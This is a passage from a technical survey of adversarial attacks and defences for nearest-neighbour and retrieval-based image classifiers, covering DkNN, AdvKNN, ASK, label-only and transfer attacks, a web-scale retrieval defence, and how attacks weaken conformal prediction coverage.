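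For ordinary kNN with k = 5, the attack uses six guide samples, three from the correct class and three from the wrong class. Three of the five votes are a majority, so the input need not move toward more than three wrong-class examples. If the attack succeeds with more guide samples, it gradually reduces their number, because each extra sample can force a larger change to the input than necessary.

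### Comparison with exact answers

For k = 1, the exact attack of Yang and colleagues shows how far each heuristic is from the true minimum. Sitawarin and Wagner compared the methods on full-size MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each digit and 200 test images. The table gives the mean l2 size of the change:

| k | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Search of 50 Voronoi cells | Exact |
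|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 | 2.75 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.97 | 2.99 | unknown |
| 5 | 3.98 | 3.09 | 3.25 | unknown |

For 1-NN, robustness estimates from the 2019 attack are about 39% too high, and those from the 2020 attack are about 11% too high. The 2019 attack took about 1 minute per 100 images, the 2020 attack 5 minutes, and the exact calculation 30 hours.

The 2020 attack finds smaller perturbations than the cell search, by under 1% for k = 3 and about 5% for k = 5. It takes 5 minutes, while the cell search takes 11 hours for k = 3 and 44 hours for k = 5. The cell search gets worse as k grows because it still checks only 50 cells. The 2020 attack's perturbations were 11% too large for k = 1 and may also be too large for k = 5, but there is no exact value to check them against.

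These averages apply only to this two-digit task. The exact average for 1-NN on all ten digits is much smaller, because more classes and more training examples put wrong-class examples closer to each input.

### The defences under the stronger attack

Sitawarin and Wagner then attacked three defences that apply kNN to a network's features, using all ten digits. The first was DkNN. The others were their own earlier defence, which takes a vote at only one layer, and their MNIST reconstruction of a scheme that Dubey and co-authors had designed to search web-scale image collections. They tested each defence on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one.

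| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean l2 change, 2019 attack | Mean l2 change, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN on pixels, k = 5 | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Single-layer kNN | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Web-scale scheme | 98.38% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer kNN, adversarially trained | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Web-scale scheme, adversarially trained | 96.80% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

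For the same networks without a neighbour vote, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean change of 1.40 on the ordinary network and 2.83 on the adversarially trained one. The networks' clean accuracies were 98.78% and 96.47%, respectively.

The stronger 2020 attack changes the ranking. Under the 2019 attack, fooling any of the three defences on the ordinary network took a perturbation of about 2.0, well above the 1.40 needed for the network alone. Under the 2020 attack, DkNN is still moderately more robust than the network and the single-layer defence slightly more so, but the web-scale scheme is less robust. On the adversarially trained network, the single-layer defence had seemed slightly more robust than the network alone, at 2.93 against 2.83, but the 2020 attack lowered its figure to 2.30. Under that attack, no defence in the table needs as large a perturbation as the adversarially trained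 network alone.

The comparison with the plain networks is less certain than that between the two surrogate attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner used one attack for the networks and another for the defences. Each result is only an upper bound on the model's average robustness radius, so a better attack on the networks could also reduce 1.40 and 2.83. Each mean comes from only 100 correctly classified images, with no measure of how much the individual changes vary. A difference such as 1.26 against 1.40 is therefore weak evidence that adding the neighbour vote makes a network less robust.

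The tests also cover only MNIST and l2. Sitawarin and Wagner searched carefully for good settings for the web-scale scheme but did not test it on the large photographs it was designed for, and they do not conclude that it fails there.

### The claim for the single-layer defence

The single-layer defence is the clearest case of a result that depended on the attack. When Sitawarin and Wagner proposed it in June 2019, they reported that an attacker needed a mean l2 change of 3.07 to fool it on MNIST, compared with the 2.3 reported for ABS, a leading defence at the time.

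The 3.07 is not directly comparable with the 2.30 in the table above because it comes from a model that the 2020 tests do not include. That model used a kNN vote on the features of an autoencoder without adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was only 95.09%. The closest match is the single-layer defence on an adversarially trained classifier, which scored 3.04 in the first paper with a clean accuracy of 97.26%.

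The set-ups still differ. The first paper used 75 neighbours, the whole test set and a simpler attack that minimised squared distances to the guide samples without a sigmoid. The 2020 paper used 5 neighbours and 100 images, and changed the settings for adversarial training. The fairest comparison is therefore within the 2020 paper, where switching from the 2019 attack to the new one, on the same model and images, reduced the apparent robustness by 22%, from 2.93 to 2.30.

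The first paper had warned that an attack might fail to find the smallest change. One of its models, adversarially trained against l-infinity changes, at first seemed very robust. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected gradient obfuscation, where a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though the model isn't robust. They tried the boundary attack, which uses only the output labels, and found that a change of about 2.0 was enough on average to fool the model.

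The boundary attack did no better than their own attack on the autoencoder and the model trained against l2 changes, which reassured them. The 2020 results show that this check is limited, because two weak attacks can produce similar figures that a third attack reduces considerably.

Even in the first results, the neighbour vote added little robustness beyond adversarial training. Fooling the adversarially trained network took a mean change of 2.91 without kNN and 3.04 with it, a difference of less than 5%. Clean accuracy, however, rose from 94.70% to 97.26%.

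The results on CIFAR-10 looked much stronger:

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Mean l2 change | Accuracy at l2 of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.99% | 0.21 | 0.2% |
| Ordinary network with kNN | 93.01% | 0.14 | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 80.45% | 1.24 | 49.2% |
| Adversarially trained network with kNN | 79.45% | 2.30 | 63.7% |

The vote made the ordinary network easier to fool, so a kNN layer does not add robustness by itself. In the adversarially trained network, the vote nearly doubled the mean change, but the kNN results again come from the older type of attack. The 2020 paper did not repeat this experiment.

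### The cost of high credibility

The figure of 1.75 for DkNN is the size of the perturbation needed to change its label. Most of the resulting images had very low credibility, so a system that rejects low-credibility inputs would have caught many of them. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore changed the stopping rule to save an altered image only if enough of its neighbours belonged to the wrong class.

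| What the attacker needs from DkNN | Mean l2 change |
|---|---|
| A wrong label | 1.75 |
| A wrong label with a credibility of at least 0.275 | 3.39 |
| A wrong label with a credibility of 1 | 4.03 |

For the second row, about 98% of the neighbours had to share the wrong label, which allows about 6 exceptions among 300. For the last row, all of them had to share it.

A change of 4.03 is about as large as switching 16 pixels from black to white. Sitawarin and Wagner found that changes of 3.39 were already clearly visible and contained features of the wrong digit. They concluded that credibility might be a good way to filter out l2 adversarial examples on MNIST, a more favourable conclusion than one would draw from DkNN's accuracy alone.

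The perturbation of 4.03 is larger than most attackers would need. A filter that required a credibility of 1 would reject many clean images, and one with a threshold of 0.1 would accept altered images with credibility well below 0.275. To pass that more realistic filter, this attack needs a perturbation between 1.75 and 3.39, and a better attack might need less. Sitawarin and Wagner say that better guide samples or a stronger attack might disprove their conclusion.

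### AdvKNN: a network that imitates the vote

Li and colleagues used a different surrogate, a network with a single fully connected layer, trained to predict how the votes of an image's nearest neighbours divide among the classes. An attacker can run FGSM or BIM on this surrogate as on any other network.

Training the layer to predict only the winning label would bring it close to the original network's own classifier, which is a poor guide to the neighbours. DkNN also adds up votes, so an attack benefits from changing the losing votes too. Li and colleagues therefore combined an ordinary classification loss with the term

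Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the share of neighbours with each label and q is the layer's prediction of that share. The term is zero when the two distributions match.

BIM with AdvKNN reduced DkNN's accuracy to 5.97% on MNIST, 10.23% on SVHN and 12.88% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 16.80%, 17.90% and 16.28% for plain BIM. But adding AdvKNN made the attack weaker against a kNN vote at a single layer on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was 7.54% with AdvKNN and 5.82% with plain BIM.

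The size of the improvement on MNIST and SVHN is uncertain. Li and colleagues say they rebuilt DkNN, and their clean accuracies differ slightly from Papernot and McDaniel's. But their results for plain FGSM and BIM on these two datasets match the earlier paper's figures exactly. If they took those results from the earlier paper, part of the improvement may come from differences between the networks rather than from the attack.

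Li and colleagues also compare their attack with the 17.44% result of the 2019 attack, which used an l-infinity budget of 0.2. They took their settings from the DkNN paper, which used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST. Their mean l2 change of 1.49, for an accuracy of 5.71%, is surprisingly small, since the 2020 attack was designed to minimise l2 and needed 1.75. The two versions of DkNN may differ in robustness, or the papers may measure the change differently.

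Their result on credibility matters more for the defence. AdvKNN produced adversarial examples with a mean credibility of 0.46 at a mean l2 change of 3.01, while the 2019 attack reached only 0.10 at 3.48. This suggests that attacks can reach high credibility with a smaller change than the 3.39 in Sitawarin and Wagner's test. However, that test required every image to reach 0.275, whereas a mean of 0.46 can include many images with very low credibility.

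### ASK: soft votes for every class

Most of these experiments used networks without adversarial training. *ASK* (Adversarial Soft k-Nearest Neighbor; Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacked neighbour votes on adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

For each class c, the attack finds the K training examples whose features are most similar to those of the input. It then computes

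S_c = exp(average similarity to these K examples / τ),

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss for an input with true label y is

−log(S_y / sum of S_c over all classes).

The fraction acts as a soft vote share for the true class. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the average similarities are 0.9 for the true class and 0.8 and 0.3 for two others. The true class then has a 73% share. If the attacker changes the first two similarities to 0.85 and 0.86, the true class's share falls to 47% and the second class leads. The attack raises the loss with repeated gradient steps within an l-infinity budget, as PGD does.

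Unlike the earlier surrogates, this one compares the true class with all the others at every step, so the attacker does not have to choose one wrong class at the start. The table shows DkNN's accuracy with K = 5 and a budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. The last column is for a network trained with the ASK defence.

| Data and layers in the vote | 2019 attack | AdvKNN | ASK attack | ASK attack on ASK defence |
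|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, block 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10, block 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% | 45.9% |
| Imagenette, block 3 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| Imagenette, block 4 | 56.5% | 44.9% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Imagenette, both | 58.4% | 50.5% | 34.5% | 35.8% |

On CIFAR-10, an evaluation with either older attack would have overstated DkNN's accuracy by 13 to 26 percentage points. The comparison does not include Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack, so it does not show which of the two newer attacks is stronger.

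The neighbour vote may still add something to adversarial training. PGD reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 31.65% at the same budget, while the vote at block 4 kept 36.7% under the ASK attack. On Imagenette, the figures were 19.6% and 26.7%. These gains of 5 and 7 points are much smaller than the near doubling of the mean l2 change that Sitawarin and Wagner reported on CIFAR-10, although the norms and networks differ. A test that counts an image as lost when any of several attacks succeeds could reduce them further.

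Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that all 50 nearest neighbours had the same label for 87% of the clean images that resisted the attack, compared with 23% of those on which it succeeded. An input deep inside its own class is harder to push into another class, as the theory of class separation suggests.

On raw MNIST pixels, the ASK attack left kNN with 76.4% accuracy at a budget of 40/255 (about 0.16) and 70.5% at 60/255 (about 0.24). Both are close to the exact robust accuracy of 1-NN at a budget of only 0.1, so although the values of k differ, the attack probably misses many adversarial examples in pixel space.

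The ASK defence is a form of adversarial training that uses two sets of adversarial examples, one generated with the network's usual loss and the other with the ASK loss. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it raised DkNN's accuracy under the ASK attack by 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 4 points on Imagenette. The CIFAR-10 network's own accuracy under PGD also rose, from 31.65% to 40.36%. These gains were measured against attacks much like those used in training, or against the older, weaker surrogates.

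The theoretical argument supports the defence better than the attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that the altered input and its correct-class neighbours have mutual information (a measure of how much one reveals about the other) of at least log(C − 1) minus the ASK loss, where C is the number of classes. A low loss therefore guarantees some mutual information, but the mutual information may remain high even when the loss is high.

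### Defences and tests from 2026

Recent work still relies on distances between features, and testing it raises the same problems. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces a network's last layer with a rule that picks the class whose prototype (average feature vector) is closest to the input's features in l2 distance. Wang argues that adversarial changes affect these distances less, in relative terms, than they affect the weighted sums of an ordinary last layer.

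This argument is incomplete, because a label changes when one class overtakes another, and the size of the relative change in a single score does not determine when that happens. For fixed prototypes w₁ and w₂ and features z,

|z − w₁|² − |z − w₂|² = 2z · (w₂ − w₁) + |w₁|² − |w₂|²,

which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The boundary between the two classes is flat, as it is for an ordinary last layer. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from where the boundary lies or from what the network learns during training, unless the attack simply fails to find the adversarial examples.

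Wang's full method also builds temporary prototypes from the network's predictions on each batch of images. A small change to an input can switch a prediction and abruptly shift these prototypes, so he warns that standard gradient attacks would give a false sense of security. He tests the defence with the Mixed Surrogate Attack, which runs AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on several white-box substitutes for the defence, including the original last layer. He reports that the method improves leading adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Using several substitutes is a sensible precaution, but the result is only an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

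*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) proves that an input keeps the same K nearest neighbours under attack if its features move only a limited distance and the gap between its distances to its neighbours is large enough. The triangle inequality guarantees this when the gap between the distances to the K-th and (K+1)-th neighbours is more than twice the distance the features move.

Both conditions are hard to meet. On an evenly sampled surface of dimension 10, the 76th neighbour is typically only about 0.1% farther away than the 75th, so a tiny movement can change the set of neighbours, even if the vote stays the same. The limit on feature movement also holds only with high probability, and an attacker will search for the rare changes that exceed it rather than choose changes at random.

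*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tests feature distances against a different kind of attack. The attack makes large, visible changes that can leave an image unrecognisable to people, while the network still gives it the original label. The detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the training data while allowing for the data's spread in each direction. With a threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, it flagged all of the altered ones. But an attacker who adapted to the detector evaded it and succeeded just as often as before.

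## Attackers with less knowledge: black-box and grey-box results

The surrogate attacks on DkNN require the network, the training set and the calibration set. Many attackers have less. They may know the network but not the neighbour vote built on it, or they may only see the answers of a running system. They then have three main options:

- A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the real one.
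- A score-based attack queries the real system and uses the numbers it returns, such as vote shares.
- A label-only attack (also known as decision-based or hard-label) queries the real system and uses only the labels.

### What a neighbour vote hides from each attack

A transfer attack works if the substitute and the real model make similar mistakes. The decision boundary of a neighbour vote follows the stored examples, so it can differ considerably from that of a network trained on the same data.

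With k = 5, each class's share of the nearest-neighbour vote is always a multiple of 0.2, and a slight change to one pixel almost never alters it. A score-based attack that estimates a gradient from differences in vote share therefore gets zero.

An attack that tries larger random changes can still succeed. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show this for XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees and whose output also changes in steps. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, the classifier's accuracy was 98.1% without an attack. Averaged over budgets up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, it was 98.0% under ZOO, which estimates gradients from small differences, and 36.2% under Square Attack, which keeps random changes that raise the loss. ZOO had more queries, and increasing its steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. They did not test nearest neighbours,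 but a nearest-neighbour vote share also changes in steps. With k = 1, the share is 0 or 1 and gives no more information than the label.

A label-only attack needs to know only which side of the boundary a point lies on, and a neighbour vote does very little to hide this. In the earlier example, the input x is at (0, 0), same-class training examples are at (0, 1) and (1, −1), and an other-class example is at (2, 0). An attacker might know none of the training examples but have an input at (3, 0) that the system assigns to the other class.

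1. The attacker queries the midpoint between (3, 0) and x, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary near (1, 0) to within 0.003.
2. From there, the attacker tries small random steps and keeps those that bring the point closer to x without losing the wrong label.
3. The point slides along the boundary to (5/6, 1/6), at a distance of 0.85 from x, which is the exact robustness radius.

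This is essentially how the Boundary Attack works. HopSkipJump speeds up the second step. It samples points around the boundary to estimate the direction perpendicular to it, as *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains. This direction exists even where the vote's gradient is zero. The boundary of 1-NN on raw pixels consists of flat pieces, so the estimate should work well except near the edges where the pieces meet.

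Label-only attacks can require many queries, especially if the starting image is very different from the original. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) reduces the number by first making changes that do not depend on the shape of the decision boundary, after which other methods can refine the image. Refusing low-credibility inputs does not in principle block such attacks, because the attacker can treat a refusal as a failed attempt, but it may force the attacker to use more queries or larger changes.

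### Transfer from other types of model

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured how often adversarial examples made on one type of MNIST classifier fooled another. kNN and the neural network resisted these examples well, while the other types were much more vulnerable. The decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples, depending on the model used to make them, and the network misclassified between 0.8% and 38%.

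The network was the model most resistant to transferred attacks, yet Papernot and colleagues could make networks misclassify almost every test image by attacking them directly with FGSM at a budget of 0.3. Resistance to transfer is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and it does not show that kNN has few adversarial examples of its own.

Examples made on one kNN classifier also transferred imperfectly to kNN classifiers with different training images. This is more likely to be because different training images put the boundary in different places than because of the missing gradient, a possible explanation that Papernot and colleagues suggest. An attacker needs a gradient only to make an adversarial example, and the second classifier labels the finished image without one.

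An attacker can also train the substitute to imitate the real classifier. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 images, asked the real classifier for their labels, trained a substitute on them, and used its gradients to choose further images to query. With about 3,600 queries, a substitute network gave the same label as kNN for 82% of MNIST test images. A logistic regression substitute, which separates classes with flat boundaries, agreed with kNN on about 71%.

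### Attacks on 1-NN and robust 1-NN

Wang and colleagues compared transfer with two white-box attacks on ordinary 1-NN, robust 1-NN (which prunes its training set) and adversarially trained 1-NN. The direct attack finds the nearest training example with a different label and moves the input straight towards it. The kernel-substitute attack replaces 1-NN with a smooth average of all training labels, in which an example at distance D has the weight

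exp(−D²/c).

The constant c is 0.1 for Halfmoon and MNIST and 0.01 for Abalone. The attack then runs FGSM on this average.

The black-box attacker did not have the training set, but had other data from the same distribution. Two rounds of queries added labelled examples to this data. The attacker then trained a kernel classifier or a neural network on it and ran FGSM on that substitute. The table shows how often each substitute gave the same label as its target on test data:

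| Target | Substitute | Halfmoon | MNIST digits 1 and 7 | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1-NN | Kernel | 95.5% | 99.3% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary 1-NN | Network | 94.4% | 99.1% | 68.6% |
| Robust 1-NN | Kernel | 97.6% | 97.6% | 90.9% |
| Robust 1-NN | Network | 94.1% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Adversarially trained 1-NN | Kernel | 96.0% | 99.3% | 73.7% |
| Adversarially trained 1-NN | Network | 95.2% | 99.2% | 68.4% |

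Wang and colleagues report accuracy under attack as curves, without listing values, but they describe how the attacks rank. The direct attack reduced accuracy more than the white-box kernel attack, and the black-box attacks were weaker than the white-box ones for every classifier. Among the black-box attacks, the kernel substitute was more effective than the network substitute. Robust 1-NN had the highest accuracy under both black-box attacks on Halfmoon and Abalone. On the digits, it did less well against the network substitute at small budgets.

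On Abalone, robust 1-NN did better than ordinary 1-NN even though the attacker had a much closer copy of the robust version, so its advantage there did not come from being hard to imitate.

A substitute can agree with its target on clean images and still be a poor guide to the target's boundary. On the digits, the network gave the same label as 1-NN for 99.1% of test images, yet its adversarial examples transferred poorly. Wang and colleagues explain that the network attack spreads its change over many pixels, including some that are dark in most images of both digits. Brightening such a pixel moves the input away from both classes equally, so it may not change which training example is nearest.

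The bisector formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the nearest training images of the two classes, a and b, differ by 1.0 in each of 80 pixels and are identical elsewhere. To change the label, the attacker's change δ must make δ · (b − a) large enough. A change with an l2 length of 3 that points straight from a to b gives a product of 3 × √80 = 26.8. If the same length is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, each pixel changes by only 0.107, and the product is at most 80 × 0.107 = 8.6, about a third as large.

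At this length, the more effective attacks added a faint horizontal stroke or the shadow of a 7 to images of the digit 1. Wang and colleagues note that the true digit is then ambiguous even to people.

Even the direct attack overestimates robustness, so the exact radii that Yang and colleagues measured are a better basis for comparing these defences.

### When the attacker has the network but ignores the vote

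A vote on network features protects much less if the attacker has the network. In Li and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a grey-box attack with plain BIM reduced the accuracy of a vote at the last convolutional layer to 2.14%, even lower than DkNN's accuracy under attack.

They also moved adversarial examples from their network to LeNet5, another MNIST network:

| Attack on the first network | LeNet5 alone | LeNet5 with kNN | LeNet5 with DkNN |
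|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.42% | 75.06% | 81.41% |
| FGSM with AdvKNN | 56.06% | 64.97% | 75.70% |
| BIM | 47.46% | 59.72% | 72.61% |
| BIM with AdvKNN | 47.55% | 56.37% | 70.04% |

BIM with AdvKNN reduced DkNN's accuracy to 5.97% on the original network, but DkNN kept 70.04% accuracy on LeNet5. The vote helps against transferred examples, but the experiment covers only one pair of networks, and the attacker did not query LeNet5 to improve the substitute.

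### Label-only attacks on neighbour classifiers

Published tests of label-only attacks on neighbour classifiers seem to be few, and recent work on such attacks mostly targets neural networks. The clearest comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who included a 2019 label-only attack by Cheng and co-authors among the earlier methods they tested. These are the average l-infinity changes needed to alter the label of 1-NN on six of their nine datasets:

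| Dataset | Exact attack | Direct attack | Kernel substitute | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Fourclass | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.137 | 0.124 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.165 | 0.112 |
| Forest cover type | 0.066 | 0.130 | 0.246 | 0.199 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 and 6 | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.140 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 0.070 | 0.161 | 0.262 | 0.251 |

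On seven of the nine datasets, the label-only attack needed smaller changes than the kernel-substitute attack, which used the whole training set. An attacker who can only query for labels can therefore do better than one who has white-box knowledge but uses it poorly. But the label-only changes were 1.4 to 4.8 times as large as the exact minimum, so surviving this attack at a given budget is weak evidence of robustness. For 3-NN on the digits, the label-only attack needed a change of 0.261, while Yang and colleagues' search of 50 cells needed 0.097.

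Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, ran the Boundary Attack on a classifier that retrieves neighbours from a hidden database. It labels a weighted average of the neighbours' features instead of the input's own features. They report that this classifier was more robust than an ordinary network under this attack and four gradient attacks.

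Zhao and Cho's gradient attacks did not target the complete system. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker ran an iterative version of FGSM on the network that supplies features for the search. At the largest change tested, the ordinary network kept 2.59% accuracy and the retrieval classifier with ten neighbours kept 55.27%. Zhao and Cho believe that the retrieval step, which has no gradient, adds to the robustness against white-box attacks, but the missing gradient may only hide the adversarial examples.

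### The web-scale defence

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, tested a hidden database on a much larger scale. They start from the idea that an attack moves an image away from the set of natural images, and try to bring it back by replacing it with similar real images:

1. Pass the suspect image through a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and compress the output of a late layer to a short list of features.
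2. Find the 50 images in the database whose features are closest in Euclidean distance.
3. Look up the class probabilities that the network gave each of these images in advance.
4. Take a weighted average of the probabilities and predict the class with the highest average.

The database needs no human labels, because the network classifies every stored image. The average therefore includes the network's mistakes on those images.

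The best weighting rule gives more weight to neighbours with a clear prediction. It subtracts each of the next 20 class probabilities from the highest one, cubes the differences and adds them up. A neighbour with a probability of 0.9 for its top class and 0.005 for each of the next 20 has a weight of 20 × 0.895³ = 14.3, while a neighbour with 0.3 for its top class and 0.035 for each of the next 20 has a weight of 0.37.

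Dubey and colleagues measure the budget as the l2 length of the change divided by the l2 length of the image. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, a budget of 0.06 means a typical change of 0.03 per pixel, or about 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs under PGD at a budget of 0.06. The grey-box attacker makes the adversarial examples on the same ResNet-50, and the black-box attacker uses a smaller ResNet-18.

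| Database | Clean images | Grey-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion images chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

The best database raises accuracy under the grey-box attack from 3.8% to 46.2%, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 8 percentage points. Even when the attacker ignores the defence, the defended model's accuracy is about a third lower than on clean images. A simpler defence, which averages predictions over several crops of the image, had almost the same grey-box accuracy, at 45.6%.

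Each doubling of the database added a roughly constant number of percentage points. Databases of images with relevant hashtags gave 1 to 4 points more than random-image databases of the same size. The 50-billion-image database did worse than the one with a billion relevant images, but it also used more heavily compressed features, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

Accuracy fell as the budget grew. Features from earlier layers lost less accuracy under attack but worked less well on clean images, because they are more sensitive to differences unrelated to an image's content.

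Dubey and colleagues then devised two white-box attacks that take repeated steps, as PGD does. PGD-PR attacks the predictions. It fixes the image's 50 nearest neighbours in advance and adds the network's loss on each, weighted by 0.05, to the usual loss. PGD-FS attacks the search by moving the image's features away from those of its neighbours, so that the search returns different images. When the attacker had full access to the billion-image database, the defence showed only limited robustness to these attacks, and Dubey and colleagues conclude that it breaks in this setting.

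Neither attack targets the vote as directly as one that uses a surrogate for it. PGD-FS does not steer the image towards any particular wrong class, and both attacks used only ten steps. Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the scheme for MNIST, attacked the vote itself, and found the scheme slightly easier to fool than the network alone.

### Can the database stay secret?

Dubey and colleagues defend the scheme mainly by arguing that a real attacker will not have the defender's images. They tested this with PGD-FS against a database of 500 million images. When the attacker had a random part of that database, accuracy fell as the part grew. When the attacker had a separate database of equal size, accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap between the two databases increased, but the defence remained effective when the overlap was small.

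These results may depend on the attack. PGD-FS moves an image away from 50 specific neighbours, and if the attacker's database is different, the defender's search may still find other images of the right class. An attack that moves an image towards a wrong class could instead rely on features that images of that class share. The mean attack, which Sitawarin and Wagner used as a baseline, moves an input towards the average of another class, and an attacker can estimate that average from similar data. It needs large, visible changes on MNIST, but a stronger attack of this kind may not.

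The images in the largest databases are public. The defender keeps secret which ones the database contains, but an attacker who knows the source and the hashtags can collect a similar set. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that relying on secrecy is insecure against an attacker with full knowledge, but argue that getting the same hundreds of millions of images is difficult in practice. They also point out that many errors are small, such as calling a golden retriever a labrador, so these figures may overstate the danger when an attacker needs an unrelated label.

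A label-only attacker doesn't need the database, because they can search for the decision boundary near an input by querying the defended system, whose answers already reflect the hidden images. None of the attacks in Dubey and colleagues' evaluation queried the defended system, so their results don't show how many queries such an attack would need or how large the changes to the input would be. A defender could limit the number of queries, but that is a separate protection.

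Queries can also reveal stored data. Each flat piece of a 1-NN boundary on raw pixels lies halfway between two training examples, which are mirror images of each other across it. An attacker who finds 784 suitable points on one piece of an MNIST boundary and already has one of the two images can reflect that image across the piece to get the other. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a related attack that recovers information about a ReLU network's hidden units from labels alone, using the places where the boundary bends.

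Copying a whole classifier through random queries may be much harder. *Model Privacy* (2025) studies attackers who use kNN to copy a function with numerical outputs. If the owner adds no noise to the answers, the upper bound on the copy's error is proportional to n^(−2α/d), where n is the number of queries, d the number of features and α the smoothness of the function. With d = 784 and α = 1, doubling the number of queries lowers this bound by less than 0.2%, though the actual error may be smaller than the bound. An attacker who wants to change one image's label needs to explore only the decision boundary around that image.

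## What an attack does to conformal coverage

Against DkNN and other methods that classify by neighbour vote, an attacker tries to change a single label. A conformal method can also return a set of labels with a stated coverage, such as 90%. An attacker can defeat it by pushing the true label out of the set or by adding so many wrong labels that the set is useless.

### Why the coverage theorem fails

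The coverage theorem holds only if the test example is exchangeable with the calibration examples. An attacker breaks this condition by altering the test input to raise the true label's score, while the threshold still reflects the clean calibration data.

Suppose 90% of clean true-label scores lie below 0.70 and 60% lie below 0.50. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 0.70. If an attacker raises every true-label score by 0.20, only the true labels that started below 0.50 stay in the prediction set, and coverage falls to 60%. In general, if the attack raises every true-label score by Δ and the threshold is q, coverage falls to the share of clean true-label scores below q − Δ.

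High accuracy on clean images does not prevent the loss of coverage. Papernot and McDaniel's plain MNIST network labelled 99.2% of clean images correctly. If the score is 1 minus the softmax output, the threshold for 90% coverage on such a network is almost certainly below 0.5. Only labels with a softmax output above 0.5 can then enter the set, and at most the network's top label meets that condition, so coverage cannot exceed accuracy. BIM with an l-infinity budget of 0.25 reduced this network's accuracy to 0.7%, so it would reduce coverage from 90% to at most 0.7%.

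That figure is deduced from measured accuracy, but direct evidence goes back to 2022. According to Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Gendler and co-authors (2022) showed that ordinary conformal prediction loses its coverage under l2 attacks.

### Attacks on coverage and attacks on set size

A set that misses the true label can still look convincing, especially if it contains one wrong label with a high softmax output. A set that contains every label always includes the true one but gives the user no information. Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that people make more accurate decisions with smaller prediction sets.

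With softmax scores, the threshold limits how large an attacker can make the prediction set. A threshold of 0.70 admits labels with a softmax output of at least 0.30, and because the outputs sum to 1, at most three labels fit. If an attack spreads the outputs evenly over ten labels, each gets 0.10 and the set is empty. An attempt to enlarge the set can therefore remove the true label.

To recover the lost coverage, a defender has to raise the threshold, which makes it easier for an attacker to get a wrong label into the prediction set. In the example above, a threshold of 0.90 restores 90% coverage under attack, but it also admits any label with a softmax output of at least 0.10, so the set can contain up to ten labels.

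### Calibrating on attacked data

One way to choose the higher threshold is to attack the calibration images too. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability does not require clean data. If the same attack alters every calibration and test image, the theorem applies to the altered images and coverage returns to 90%.

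In practice, the defender does not know the attacker's budget. Qian and Xing studied what happens when the calibration budget ε_cal differs from the test budget ε_test. For small budgets, a direct expansion gives a coverage of about

(1 − α) − g × c × (ε_test − ε_cal).

Here g is the density of true-label scores at the threshold, and c is the average rate at which the attack raises scores there as its budget grows. Coverage is on target when the attacker uses the budget the defender assumed, below target when the attacker uses more, and above target when the attacker uses less.

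Qian and Xing's printed formula differs from this one. It includes the difference between the budgets twice and bounds an absolute error by an expression that can be negative. The general pattern still follows from the corrected expansion.

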